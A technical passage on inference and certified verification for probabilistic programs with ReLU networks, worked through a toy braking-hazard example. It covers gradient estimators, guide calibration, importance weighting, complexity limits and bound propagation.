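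The score estimator fails on the same model if the guide draws v uniformly between θ − 1 and θ + 1. The guide's density is one half at every draw, whatever θ is, so every gradient estimate is zero and training leaves θ at its starting value, even though the best value is 1.

Lee, Rival and Yang (2022), in *Smoothness Analysis for Probabilistic Programs with Application to Optimised Variational Inference*, automated the choice between the estimators. Their analysis finds the variables for which a program's density is smooth, and uses the pathwise estimator for those and the score estimator for the rest. On 14 Pyro programs, its results agreed with analysis by hand. Pyro's default choice was unsound on two of them. One was a small program with a jump like the one above, and the other was Attend-Infer-Repeat, where a latent variable appears in a denominator.

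A ReLU has no derivative at zero, so an analysis that required differentiability couldn't justify even the score estimator for many of these programs. Lee and colleagues therefore require only local Lipschitz continuity, a weaker condition which means that near any point the function's slope stays below some limit. Every ReLU network meets it, whatever its weights, and so does the braking program. The proof that the gradients are right on average also needs a regularity condition, which someone has to check separately.

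Wagner (2023), in *Fast and Correct Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programming*, proved that if a program terminates with probability 1 and uses suitable basic functions, its density is differentiable almost everywhere, meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. The jump at v = 0 is one of those exceptions, but it still makes the gradient wrong. Wagner's method replaces each jump with a smooth curve that gets steeper as training proceeds. The thesis proves that this method converges to stationary points of the original objective, which are points where its gradient is zero.

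Becker and colleagues added programmable variational inference to Gen. The programmer labels each random draw with an estimator, and the compiler checks the labels. A draw with the pathwise label has a special type for numbers that the program must use smoothly. The comparison v > 0 doesn't accept that type, so the compiler rejects the program above until the programmer chooses another label. Becker and colleagues prove that the gradient estimates are right on average for any program that passes these checks. The theorem covers user-written objectives as well as the ELBO.

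The guarantee that gradients are correct depends on two conditions that the types don't check. The objective has to be finite, which rules out the regression example, and a technical condition has to limit how much the gradient varies. Even when both hold, correct gradients only lead training towards a local optimum, which may be a poor guide.

### How wrong can a well-defined guide be?

The normal guide with the posterior's exact mean and variance passes every check so far, yet after a reading of 3.5 it puts the hazard at 0.032 instead of 0.045. This guide already has the smallest divergence of any normal distribution, in the direction that neural posterior estimation uses, so a bigger network or more training couldn't improve it by that measure. The remaining error comes from the choice of a normal distribution.

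Amortisation adds another error, since one set of weights has to serve every possible reading. Suppose a simple guide has a mean that is a linear function of y and the same spread for every reading. With unlimited simulated training data, its mean would settle at about 0.71y − 1.22 and its spread at 0.63. After a reading of 3.5, it would put the hazard at 0.125, nearly three times the true figure. The amortisation gap is the difference between the distribution the network returns for a reading and the best one in its family for that reading. A larger network can narrow the gap, but inspecting its weights doesn't show how much of the gap remains at 3.5.

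Branches make guides harder to fit. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2023), in *Rethinking Variational Inference for Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*, give an example that draws x from a standard normal, then draws a second variable near −3 if x is negative and near 3 otherwise. A noisy reading of 2 for the second variable makes a positive x more likely, so the posterior density of x jumps by a factor of 11 at zero. Automatic guides usually copy the program's branches and use a single smooth distribution for x, which can't reproduce the jump. The paper instead fits a separate guide to each path through the program and combines them, which gave much better results. The method finds paths by running the program forward, so it can miss some. The ELBO is still a valid lower bound when a path is missing, but importance sampling needs a guide that covers every path with posterior probability.

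If we knew the guide's divergence from the posterior, we could bound its error on any event. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (2026) uses the fact that looking at only part of an outcome can't increase a divergence. The normal guide's divergence, without rounding, is 0.027, so the divergence for whether the hazard occurs can be at most 0.027. Since the guide estimates the hazard's probability at 0.032, the true probability can be at most about 0.091. This bound is correct but twice the true value, and we usually can't calculate it because computing the divergence requires log p(data).

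### Testing a guide on simulated data

A model can generate any number of test cases with known latents. If a guide's 90% intervals contain the true latent less than 90% of the time, the guide is overconfident. *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of test on several neural methods and on older methods that accept simulations resembling the data. All of them could produce overconfident posteriors. Ensembles of trained networks were more reliable but could still be overconfident.

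Simulation-based calibration is a more detailed version of the test. For the braking program, it would work as follows:

1. Draw z from the prior and run the program to get a reading y.
2. Give y to the guide and draw 99 values from it.
3. Record the rank of the true z among those 99 values, and repeat many times.

If the guide matched the posterior, the true z would come from the same distribution as the other 99 values, so all 100 ranks would be equally likely. Too many ranks at the two ends mean that the guide is too narrow. *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* (2026) summarises the same idea in one number by comparing the intended and actual coverage of intervals at 20 levels, from 0.5% to 99.5%. *Neural Simulation-based Inference with Hierarchical Priors for Detached Eclipsing Binaries* (2026) used 4,999 simulated star systems to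 test a guide for 16 parameters. Coverage was close to the intended levels, though the guide was slightly overconfident about one parameter.

These tests average over all readings, so a guide that ignores the sensor and always returns the prior passes, because the true z and the guide's draws come from the same distribution. It would put the hazard at 0.0228 after every reading. This is one reason to measure contraction too, as *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision* does. Contraction is how much narrower the guide's answer is than the prior, and for this guide it would be zero.

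Less extreme failures are harder to spot. Only about one reading in twelve is 3.5 or higher, so a guide's 95% intervals could contain the truth 97% of the time for lower readings and only 73% of the time for higher ones, and still have 95% coverage overall. The guide would then be least reliable when the car is in most danger.

The tests also don't check whether the simulator is accurate. *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) notes that an amortised guide approximates the right answer for its training simulator, "not a universally optimal one". If the slipperiness of real roads has a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the correct hazard after a reading of 3.5 is 0.097, but a guide perfectly trained on the braking program would still give 0.045.

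Results can also get much worse outside the training range. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* (2026) tested one network on many different models. Its 90% intervals contained the truth 87.5% of the time on problems within that range. Beyond it, they did so 57% of the time on datasets with 384 to 1,024 observations and 74% of the time on problems with 24 to 64 unknowns. Each of these last two tests had only 40 problems, but drops this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

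### Guarantees for amortised posteriors

*CP4SBI* (2025) notes that amortised methods lack an explicit guarantee for a finite amount of data, and adds one through conformal calibration, which treats the network as a black box. For the braking program, the basic version would simulate 999 new pairs of z and y and score each pair by how improbable z is under the guide, given y. The 950th smallest score would be the cutoff. The region for any later reading consists of every z whose score is at or below the cutoff.

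A new simulated pair is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ordering of scores, so its z falls inside the region with probability 95%. This probability is exact for 999 calibration pairs and any weights, provided that no scores tie. A bad guide keeps the same coverage but produces regions that are too large to be useful.

The 95% coverage is again an average over readings, and even the guide that always returns the prior achieves it. CP4SBI therefore adjusts the regions locally so that the coverage holds approximately for particular kinds of data. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (2025) guarantees, for a single posterior of any shape, that the region's posterior probability is at least the chosen level on average over the calibration draws. But those draws must come from that posterior, and an amortised guide supplies draws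 only from an approximation of it.

*Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* changes the training so that the network tends to err towards intervals that are too wide. The paper proves that the ordinary coverage error is at most the square root of half a divergence-based measure of miscoverage. It is therefore sensible to minimise that measure, but how small it gets on a given problem has to be tested empirically.

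The engineer with the braking program needs a proven limit on the probability of one event after one particular reading, based only on the network's output. None of this work seems to provide one.

### The network as a proposal

Importance weighting comes closer, because it compares every draw with the model. In the braking program, the normal guide puts 3.2% of its draws above z = 2. Those draws have 1.38 times the average weight, which raises their share to the correct 4.5%. If the guide covers the posterior's support, the weighted answer converges to the exact one as the number of draws grows. The network then only proposes values, and its mistakes increase the number of draws needed without changing the answer they converge to.

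Ten thousand weighted draws from the normal guide are equivalent to about 9,600 exact posterior draws, and the typical error in the hazard is 0.0025. Ten thousand from the linear guide, which gave 0.125 on its own, are equivalent to only about 7,200. But the typical error in the hazard is smaller, at 0.0015, because the linear guide's wider spread puts more draws above 2. In 2010, Harik and Shazeer made the related point that the ideal guide for estimating the probability of the data differs from the ideal guide for estimating the joint probability of the hypothesis and the data.

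Guides can also be trained to be good proposals. On a toy problem in which the posterior forms a circle, Becker and colleagues found that an ordinary normal guide covers only one edge. They then trained it with an objective that rewards good weighted samples. When they picked one of 30 draws with probability proportional to its weight, the resulting samples covered more of the circle.

The main danger is a few enormous weights, which occur when the guide almost never draws values that are plausible under the posterior. The Pareto k diagnostic checks for them by fitting a standard heavy-tailed curve to the largest weights. The curve's shape parameter, k, is larger when the tail is heavier. If k is below 0.5, the weights have finite variance, and by a common rule of thumb, values of k up to about 0.7 are acceptable.

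The braking program shows how the diagnostic can mislead. For large z, the posterior falls off like a normal distribution with variance 0.2, while the guide has variance 0.13. In that tail k is 1 − 0.13/0.2, or 0.35, which is fine. Below z = 0, however, the stopping distance is always 1, so the reading contains no information about z and the posterior falls off like the prior, with variance 1. In this tail k is 0.87, so the weights have infinite variance.

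Ten thousand draws would almost certainly not reveal this. The weights on that side exceed the average only below z = −0.41, and only about one in 1.5 million of the guide's draws falls there. This does no harm here, because the posterior probability of that region is less than 1 in 100,000, but we know that only from the exact calculation. The diagnostic could look just as good if a guide missed a region where the posterior had substantial probability.

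For any network, drawing one value in ten from the prior instead of the guide caps every weight at ten times the highest possible likelihood. In the braking program that cap is about 8, or 67 times the average weight, so the variance is finite and ordinary error bars become valid for large samples. For an image with hundreds of pixels, however, the highest likelihood can be astronomically larger than the average, which makes the cap too high to help.

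Convergence in the limit also doesn't guarantee better results from a realistic number of draws. *Amortized Factor Inference Networks for Posterior Inference* tested importance weighting with 4,096 proposals on problems within the network's training range. Coverage of the 90% intervals was 87.1%, about the same as without weighting.

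## What does a network in the model itself hide from analysis?

A network in the guide can be wrong and still lead to the right answer, because importance weighting compares its proposals with the model, but a network in the model has no such check. If training had given the second ReLU of the braking program a weight of −0.8 instead of −1, the stopping distance would exceed 4 whenever z exceeds 1.83. The probability of the hazard would be 0.033 instead of 0.0228, above the specification's limit of 0.03. Better inference would only compute 0.033 more precisely, because that is the correct answer for the altered program.

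A network in the model also makes probabilities expensive to compute, and it can leave the latent variables without a fixed meaning.

### Exact answers, one piece at a time

If the stopping distance were a straight-line function of z, the posterior would be normal and a textbook formula would give it. *SPPL* (Saad, Rinard and Mansinghka, 2020) describes a language that finds exact answers automatically by restricting what programmers can write. The language rules out unbounded loops, calculations that combine several random variables, and arbitrary continuous priors on a distribution's parameters. The paper lists neural networks among the models it can't express. In the braking program, the line that computes d might be allowed, because d depends on z alone, but the sensor line would not be, because it uses a continuous random quantity as the mean of another distribution. Some symbolic systems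 accept more programs but can return an integral they couldn't simplify.

Exact answers still exist in principle for ReLU networks, because they consist of linear pieces. An activation pattern lists which ReLUs are on and which are off, and each pattern has its own linear formula. The inputs that produce a given pattern form a convex region with flat sides, known as a polytope. With two ReLUs there are four possible patterns, but one of them never occurs in the braking program:

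| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Range of z | Stopping distance | Prior probability | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | z ≤ 0 | 1 | 0.500 | never |
| on | off | 0 < z ≤ 1 | 1 + 2z | 0.341 | never |
| on | on | z > 1 | z + 2 | 0.159 | when z > 2 |
| off | on | none | – | 0 | – |

*Probabilistic ML Verification via Weighted Model Integration* (Morettin, Passerini and Sebastiani, 2024) turns this into a general method. The software lists every region in which the event occurs and each ReLU stays either on or off, integrates the prior density over each region, and adds up the results. A conditional probability is the ratio of two such totals. Most exact solvers of this kind need densities built from polynomials, so a normal prior would have to be approximated. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) handles normal priors directly. It shows that the probability of each linear formula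 equals the probability that a correlated normal vector lands in a particular orthant, the higher-dimensional version of a quadrant.

### How many pieces there are

A network with n ReLUs has 2^n conceivable patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, show that far fewer usually occur. For a single hidden layer with k inputs and weights in general position, the number of regions is

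C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, k)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i ReLUs out of n. The braking program has n = 2 and k = 1, which gives 1 + 2 = 3. When n is much larger than k, the sum is roughly n^k / k!. Hanin and Rolnick prove a similar bound, up to a constant, on the average number of regions per unit volume in deeper networks with random weights. They also trained networks on handwritten digits and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices of the input space. The count started near n²/2, or about 1,800 for 60 ReLUs, and changed little during training.

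On average, then, the number of latents matters more than the number of ReLUs. A decoder with 20 latents and one layer of 400 ReLUs has about 3 × 10³³ regions, which is far fewer than 2^400 but still too many for any computer to list.

Specially chosen weights can produce far more pieces than the average. Two ReLUs can fold the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. Repeating this fold in 30 layers produces more than a billion pieces with only 60 ReLUs and a single latent.

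Morettin and colleagues measured how long the calculation takes on a network with three inputs and three layers of 32 ReLUs, which has about 150,000 regions by the n^k / k! estimate. They tested whether the network's prediction would change with probability above 0.1 in a small neighbourhood of a test point. This took 7.9 seconds on average for neighbourhoods of size 0.01 and 276 seconds for size 0.1. Identifying the ReLUs that can't switch within the neighbourhood cut these times to 0.35 and 71 seconds. At size 0.2, even with that shortcut, the points that failed the test took 84 minutes on average. Splitting the problem into parts and stopping once the total passed the threshold reduced this to 46 minutes. Even a single region can be hard to handle, because computing the volume of a polytope in high dimensions, or just bounding it with a guaranteed error, is NP-hard.

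### What complexity theory rules out

A cleverer method might avoid listing the pieces. The simplest question is whether the hazard can happen at all. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) formalize this as whether some input to a ReLU network satisfies one given set of linear inequalities while its output satisfies another. They prove that this problem is NP-complete, repairing flaws in an earlier proof. Given the right activation pattern, the rest is a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. No known method always finds that pattern in polynomial time, and one that did would let us solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, but it remains NP-hard even for networks with only one layer and one output.

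A safety proof has to establish that no input leads to the hazard. One bad input is enough to prove a network unsafe, but there may be no comparably short proof that a network is safe. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that checking whether all allowed inputs lead to allowed outputs is coNP-hard for two-layer networks.

Having few latents doesn't make analysis easy in the worst case. Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* that reachability is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and only four ReLUs per layer, if the network can be deep. With one ReLU per layer, reachability can be decided in polynomial time. Their proof stores a list of true and false values in a single number, using the base-4 digit 1 for true and 3 for false.

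Computing the hazard's probability means counting the inputs that cause it. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting the points on a finite input grid that violate a given property is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In their small example, 8,951 of 10,201 grid points violate the property, so the probability of a violation is 87.7% if all grid points are equally likely. Bournez and colleagues prove the same hardness for networks with three ReLUs per layer when the input is one of 2^n coded numbers. In that setting, even deciding whether more than half of the inputs produce zero is complete for PP, a class that contains NP. It is not known whether these two results extend to every real input between 0 and 1.

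A good approximation would be enough for a safety argument, but even that can be hard to compute. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (Feischl, Grässle and Zehetgruber, 2025) studies the average output of a ReLU network over a cube of inputs. Random sampling with N steps of computation estimates this average with an error that shrinks roughly like 1/√N, so each extra decimal digit takes about a hundred times as much computation. The paper proves that no algorithm can improve on this power of N for all networks with three hidden layers, even if it can read every weight, unless the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. This widely believed but unproved hypothesis is that trying every assignment is essentially the best way to solve logical formulas with long clauses.

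The proof turns a formula with n variables into a network that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution. If the formula has a solution, the network outputs 1 on a region with volume at least (2 + δ)^−n, where δ can be any small positive number. An algorithm accurate enough to tell these cases apart would therefore decide whether the formula has a solution. The argument also works for the probability of an event, because the probability that the output is above one half is zero if there is no solution and at least (2 + δ)^−n if there is one.

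Averages are easy to compute for networks with one hidden layer, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In the braking program, the average stopping distance is 1 + 2 × 0.399 − 0.083, or about 1.71. The probability that d exceeds 4 doesn't split up this way, because it depends on both ReLUs at once.

All these results concern the worst case, and the hard networks in the proofs encode logical formulas, so trained networks may be easier to analyze. Feischl and colleagues leave open whether some useful class of networks allows faster algorithms. The results also don't rule out correct but loose bounds, which other methods can propagate through a network with much less computation.

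### Latent variables without a fixed meaning

The other problem is that a specification depends on what its variables mean, which unlimited computing power wouldn't settle. Since z is supposed to be slipperiness, an engineer might require that z exceed 2 with probability below 0.03. Suppose training had instead produced the same network with z replaced by −z. The sensor readings would have exactly the same distribution, because the normal prior is symmetric, but z would measure grip and the hazard would occur when z is below −2. A proof that z exceeds 2 with probability 0.0228 would still be correct, but it would give the probability of the safest roads instead of the hazardous ones.

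With more than one latent, there are infinitely many ways for this to happen. In the autoencoder of Bingham and colleagues, the decoder multiplies its 20 standard normal latents, z, by a table of weights, W. Take any rotation matrix R, with transpose Rᵀ, rotate the latents, and undo the rotation in the weights:

z′ = zR,  W′ = RᵀW,  so  z′W′ = zRRᵀW = zW

The rotated latents are also 20 independent standard normals, so the two models generate every image with the same probability, and which one is right cannot be determined from any amount of image data.

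For example, suppose the braking program had a second latent, the car's load, that affected some other reading. Rotating the two latents by 45 degrees would make the first coordinate the sum of slipperiness and load, divided by √2. That coordinate would still exceed 2 with probability 0.0228, but the stopping distance would exceed 4 in only about a third of those runs.

A specification about d would still apply after the rotation, because the distribution of d stays the same and the hand-written sensor line relates d to readings in known units. If a second network replaced that line, d could lose its meaning too.

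The same problem arises for independent latents with other continuous distributions, because one can stretch each latent into a normal shape, rotate them all, and reverse the stretching. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that learning to separate the underlying factors from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about both the models and the data. In their experiments, they also found no reliable way to pick out the well-separated models without supervision. A longer version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that the standard measures of separation don't always agree.

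Khemakhem and colleagues responded with a positive result in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019). Their models include an extra observed variable, u, that changes the prior on the latents. For roads, u might be the weather report. In a time series it can be the time or the history so far. The theorem assumes that:

- the latents are independent of each other once u is known, and their distributions come from a standard family such as the normal;
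- the decoder never maps two different settings of the latents to the same output;
- u takes enough values with different enough effects. For 20 normal latents whose means and variances both change, that means at least 41 values.

The model then determines the latents up to a linear transformation. *I Don't Need u* (2021) restates the extra conditions that leave only the order of the latents and a separate rescaling of each unknown. They require that at least two features of each latent's distribution, such as its mean and variance, vary with u, and that the decoder have second derivatives.

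The first of these extra conditions matters because it helps rule out rotations of the latents. *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling* (2022) describes a version in which u changes only the means and every variance stays at 1. Rotating the latents and all their means together then changes nothing observable. If the variances differ and change with u, a rotation generally makes the latents correlated, which violates the model's assumptions.

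These assumptions are hard to meet. The braking program's network breaks the rule that different latent values must give different outputs, because every z below 0 gives d = 1, and a ReLU decoder has no second derivatives where its linear pieces meet. *I Don't Need u* notes that the theory also requires an infinitely flexible network, infinite data, a guide family that contains the true posterior, and training that reaches the global maximum of the ELBO. Even if all of this held, someone would still have to measure real roads to find out which latent represented slipperiness and what a value of 2 meant.

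### What the network buys

An engineer could instead write the whole model by hand, for example by replacing the braking program's network with the best-fitting straight line, d = 1.71 + 0.84z. Inference would become a textbook formula, and anyone could read the model. But the line would underestimate stopping distances on icy roads and put the hazard at 0.0033, about a seventh of the true figure, so an exact calculation on it would be less useful than a rough one on the network.

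Baudart and colleagues argue that a hand-written model is easier to explain than a network because it directly describes the world as the programmer understands it. A network finds useful features automatically, but explaining them in real-world terms takes reverse engineering. They also contrast the success of probabilistic models on small datasets with that of deep learning on large ones. Their study is qualitative, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses for a given gain in readability.

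Morettin and colleagues measured analysis times, although they compared two learned models instead of a learned and a hand-written one. They trained a ReLU network and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the same artificial task. The network classified every test case correctly and the forest 85% of them. Checking a neighbourhood of size 0.1 took 71 seconds on average for the network, about 50 times as long as the 1.4 seconds for the forest.

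High accuracy can also hide basic mistakes. In another of their experiments, a small network predicted whether a person earns more than $35,000 a year from weekly hours, hourly wage and years of experience. The prediction should never switch from yes to no when one of these goes up. The network was 90% accurate, but in one training scenario it broke this rule for one of the inputs in about 20% of the input space. A hand-written formula that multiplied hours by wage would obviously obey the rule for hours and wage.

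### Keeping part of the program readable

A programmer can also write some of the structure by hand and leave the rest to a network. Attend-Infer-Repeat, the model that finds several objects in an image, works like this. In outline, its generative program is:

```
n ~ number of objects
repeat n times:
    where ~ position and size
    what ~ Normal(0, I)              # appearance code
    patch = decoder(what)            # a neural network
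    add patch to the image at where
```

The appearance code has the same rotation problem as the autoencoder's latents, so a specification shouldn't refer to its third coordinate. The count and the positions don't have this problem, because ordinary code determines what they do. If n is 2, the program adds exactly two patches, and `where` fixes the place and size of each, whatever the decoder's weights are. The prior probability of more than three patches depends only on the first line, so computing it doesn't require analysing the network.

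However, the code guarantees this only for patches, not for objects. The decoder could draw two digits in one patch, or half a digit in each of two, which would make the count wrong. It could also draw every digit slightly to the left of the patch's centre, which would shift all the positions. But it can't draw outside the patch, so the patch's size limits the error in position, and a rule about where objects are can allow for that error with a safety margin. A rule about what the objects are would need labelled examples to establish what the appearance code means.

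## How are certified bounds carried through a network with random inputs?

Hand-written code can limit what a program does with a network's output, but verifying a rule about the output itself requires a bound on the network. Listing every linear piece of the network gives an exact answer but soon takes too much computation. A certified bound takes less work because it only has to show that the output stays on one side of a limit for a whole set of inputs. If the inputs are random, the probability of that set counts towards the probability that the output is on that side of the limit.

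### Intervals

Interval propagation is the simplest form of bound propagation. It starts with a range for each input and computes a range for every later number in the network, one operation at a time. A sum adds the lower ends and adds the upper ends, a negative multiplier swaps the two ends, and a ReLU replaces any negative end with zero. This takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice, and the true output can't lie outside the final range.

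When z is between 1 and 2 in the braking program, the first ReLU outputs between 1 and 2, which the program doubles to between 2 and 4. The second ReLU receives z − 1 and outputs between 0 and 1. Combining these bounds gives a stopping distance d between 1 + 2 − 1 = 2 and 1 + 4 − 0 = 5. But for these values of z, d equals z + 2, which runs from 3 to 4, so the computed interval is three times as wide as the true range.

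The excess arises because z appears twice. Reaching 5 would require z = 2 in the first ReLU and z = 1 in the second. Intervals keep the range of each ReLU but not the fact that both outputs rise together, so the subtraction pairs values that no single z can produce. For any box of width w above z = 1, this error adds w at each end of the range of d. In a deep network, such errors carry from one layer into the next.

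### From ranges to probabilities

To bound the hazard's probability, a verifier divides the latent space into boxes and computes an output range for each. A box is safe if its range shows that d never exceeds 4, unsafe if it shows that d always does, and undecided otherwise. The prior gives the probability of each box. The hazard's probability is at least the total for the unsafe boxes and at most the total for the unsafe and undecided boxes.

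A normal latent has no largest value, so we have to cut it off somewhere. Cutting at −4 and 4 leaves a probability of 0.00006 outside, which counts as undecided. With boxes of width 1, the five boxes below z = 1 are safe. The other three come out as follows:

| Box | Range of d from intervals | True range of d | Verdict | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 2 to 5 | 3 to 4 | undecided | 0.1359 |
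| 2 to 3 | 3 to 6 | 4 to 5 | undecided | 0.0214 |
| 3 to 4 | 4 to 7 | 5 to 6 | unsafe | 0.0013 |

(A range that only touches 4 is good enough for a verdict, because d equals exactly 4 at a single value of z, which has probability zero.)

So the probability of the hazard lies between 0.001 and 0.159. These bounds are correct, but they don't settle whether the program meets its limit of 0.03. With boxes of width 0.25, only the two boxes between 1.75 and 2.25 stay undecided, and the bounds tighten to 0.012 and 0.040. Eighty boxes of width 0.1 give bounds of 0.018 and 0.029, which proves that the program meets the limit. The undecided boxes are always the two next to z = 2, so the gap between the bounds shrinks roughly in proportion to the box width.

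### Linear bounds

Linear bound propagation bounds the output between two linear functions of the input, which keeps the dependence on the input that intervals lose. The best-known version is CROWN, published in 2018. Affine steps need no approximation, and neither does a ReLU that is always on or always off within the input box.

If the box edges are at whole numbers, both points where the braking program's ReLUs switch fall on edges, so no ReLU switches inside a box. For z between 1 and 2, linear bounds let 1 + 2z − (z − 1) simplify to z + 2, which gives the correct range of 3 to 4. With the same eight boxes, intervals gave 0.001 to 0.159, while linear bounds give 0.02272 to 0.02278. The remaining gap comes entirely from the discarded tail.

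It was lucky that the creases fell on the edges. When a ReLU can switch inside a box, the method replaces it with two straight lines. If the ReLU's input x runs from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) describes how the bounds then pass backwards from the output to the input, with one of the two lines replacing each switching ReLU. It attributes much of this calculation's success to how well it runs on graphics processors.

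Take a single box from z = 0 to z = 4. The first ReLU is always on. The second receives between −1 and 3, so its upper line is 3z/4, and with α = 1 its lower line is z − 1. The program subtracts this ReLU, so the upper line gives the lower bound on d:

1 + 1.25z ≤ d ≤ z + 2

These two functions are much more useful than two numbers. The stopping distance can't exceed 4 unless z exceeds 2, and it must exceed 4 once z exceeds 2.4. Since d = 1 when z is below zero, this one box is enough to put the hazard probability between 0.0082 and 0.0228. The slope α matters a lot, so modern verifiers tune these slopes by gradient methods. With α = 0, the upper function would be 1 + 2z and the upper bound on the hazard probability would be 0.067.

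Boxes can also bound a posterior. After a sensor reading of 3.5, the range of d in each box gives a range for the likelihood. Multiplying that range by the box's prior probability bounds the box's contribution to the numerator and denominator in Bayes' rule. With 32 boxes of width 0.25 and linear bounds, the probability of the hazard after this reading is between 0.024 and 0.075, and narrower boxes tighten these bounds toward the true value of 0.045. Tests of a guide couldn't supply a proven limit for one particular reading, but this method does so without using a guide.

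### Branch and bound

Branch and bound automates the choice of where to split. The verifier bounds the whole problem, splits it if the result is undecided, bounds the parts, and repeats. It can split the range of an input, as above, or consider separately the cases where a neuron's ReLU is on and off, since the ReLU is exactly linear in each.

Two neuron splits are enough for the braking program. Without splitting, z ranges from −4 to 4, both ReLUs can be on or off, and the linear bounds of 0.003 to 0.84 are nearly useless. Splitting the first ReLU gives an off case, where d = 1, and an on case, which we have just bounded. Splitting the second ReLU as well makes every case linear.

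| Method | Pieces | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, width 1 | 8 | 0.0013 | 0.159 |
| Intervals, width 0.25 | 32 | 0.012 | 0.040 |
| Intervals, width 0.1 | 80 | 0.018 | 0.029 |
| Linear bounds, no split | 1 | 0.003 | 0.84 |
| Linear bounds, first ReLU split | 2 | 0.0082 | 0.0228 |
| Linear bounds, both ReLUs split | 3 | 0.02272 | 0.02278 |

### A bound for Gaussian latents

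Most network verifiers perform a worst-case check of whether any allowed input breaks the rule. Dvijotham, Garnelo and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Verification of deep probabilistic models* that this check is pointless for a model with normally distributed latents, because improbable but possible extreme values can make the network output garbage. In the braking program, d grows without bound as z does, so the worst-case answer is "unsafe" for any limit on d.

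They ask for something weaker. Let x be an ordinary input that the user supplies, z a vector of standard normal latents, and m(x, z) the amount by which the output breaks the rule, so that a negative m is fine. The specification is that for every x in a given range,

P( m(x, z) ≥ 0 ) ≤ ε

The proof of such a statement starts with a box for z. Bound propagation then computes a range for every neuron from this box and the range for x.

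The next step is to find the largest possible m. This is hard because each layer's values have to match what the previous layer produces. Dvijotham and colleagues use the Lagrangian dual, a standard tool from optimisation, which adds to m each mismatch between layers multiplied by a number λ. A real run of the network has no mismatches, so its total is still m. They then let each neuron take whatever value in its own range makes the total largest, regardless of the other neurons. This can only raise the total, so it gives an upper bound on m for any choice of the λs. Each neuron's maximisation usually has a closed formula.

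The latents enter the network through the first affine step only, and the calculation leaves them alone instead of maximising over them. What comes out is a linear function of z:

m(x, z) ≤ g + v·z, for all x in the range and all z in the box

The number g and the vector v depend on the λs and on the box. Since z is standard normal, v·z is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation ‖v‖, the length of v. The probability that g + v·z is at least zero is therefore Φ(g/‖v‖), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

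Outside the box the inequality may fail, so the proof counts every draw there as a violation. Adding the two parts gives the theorem:

P( m(x, z) ≥ 0 ) ≤ Φ(g/‖v‖) + P( z outside the box )

A larger box makes the second term smaller, but it also widens the neurons' ranges, which loosens the linear bound in the first term. Gradient descent can search for good λs and box edges together, and the bound is valid wherever the search stops.

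In the braking program, with a box from −4 to 4, the best linear bound is d ≤ z + 5, and the total is 0.84. With a box from −2.6 to 1.85, suitable λs give d ≤ 3.992 + 0.0015z, which stays below 4 throughout the box. The first term is then negligible, and the total is the probability of leaving the box, 0.037. This is close to the lowest total the formula can give here, but it is too high to prove the limit of 0.03 because the formula treats every road with z above 1.85 as a hazard.

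In their experiment, Dvijotham and colleagues trained a neural process on cumulative distribution functions, which rise from 0 to 1. A neural process is a network that learns a distribution over functions. They gave it a few points from a curve it hadn't seen and bounded its predictions elsewhere on the curve. The part they verified has three hidden layers of 64 ReLUs. For each input interval of width 0.02, they computed an upper limit that the prediction stays below with probability at least 99%, and a lower limit in the same way. Both limits rose from left to right, as a cumulative distribution function should.

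That is a small network and a fairly modest property. Rising limits don't prove that each sampled curve rises, since a curve can wiggle between them. The paper does show how to state that every curve rises, by feeding the network two inputs and comparing the outputs. The guarantees also weaken when combined. Fifty stretches cover the inputs from 0 to 1, each with a risk of at most 1% that a sampled curve exceeds the upper limit there. Adding these risks proves only that a curve stays below all the upper limits with probability at least one half.

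### Verifiers for probabilities

Wang and Tsiotras apply branch and bound with neuron splits to probabilities. Each branch in their method, BaB-prob, fixes some ReLUs as on or off. Linear bounds on the output and on those ReLUs' inputs give lower and upper limits on the probability that a random input belongs to the branch and satisfies the specification. The algorithm adds up these limits over all branches. If the totals are inconclusive, it takes the branch with the widest gap between its limits and splits another neuron there. Wang and Tsiotras prove that for ReLU networks this process always ends with the right answer.

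One version splits neurons in order, starting from the first layer, where the linear bounds are still exact. Another picks the neurons whose splits should improve the bounds most, and does better on convolutional networks. The tests added a small amount of normal noise to an input and checked whether the network's answer stayed the same with probability at least 0.95, with a limit of 120 seconds per case. On a handwritten-digit classifier with six hidden layers of 256 ReLUs, the ordered version solved every case, in 6 seconds on average. PROVEN, an older method that uses linear bounds without splitting, solved 23%, as did a method that splits inputs.

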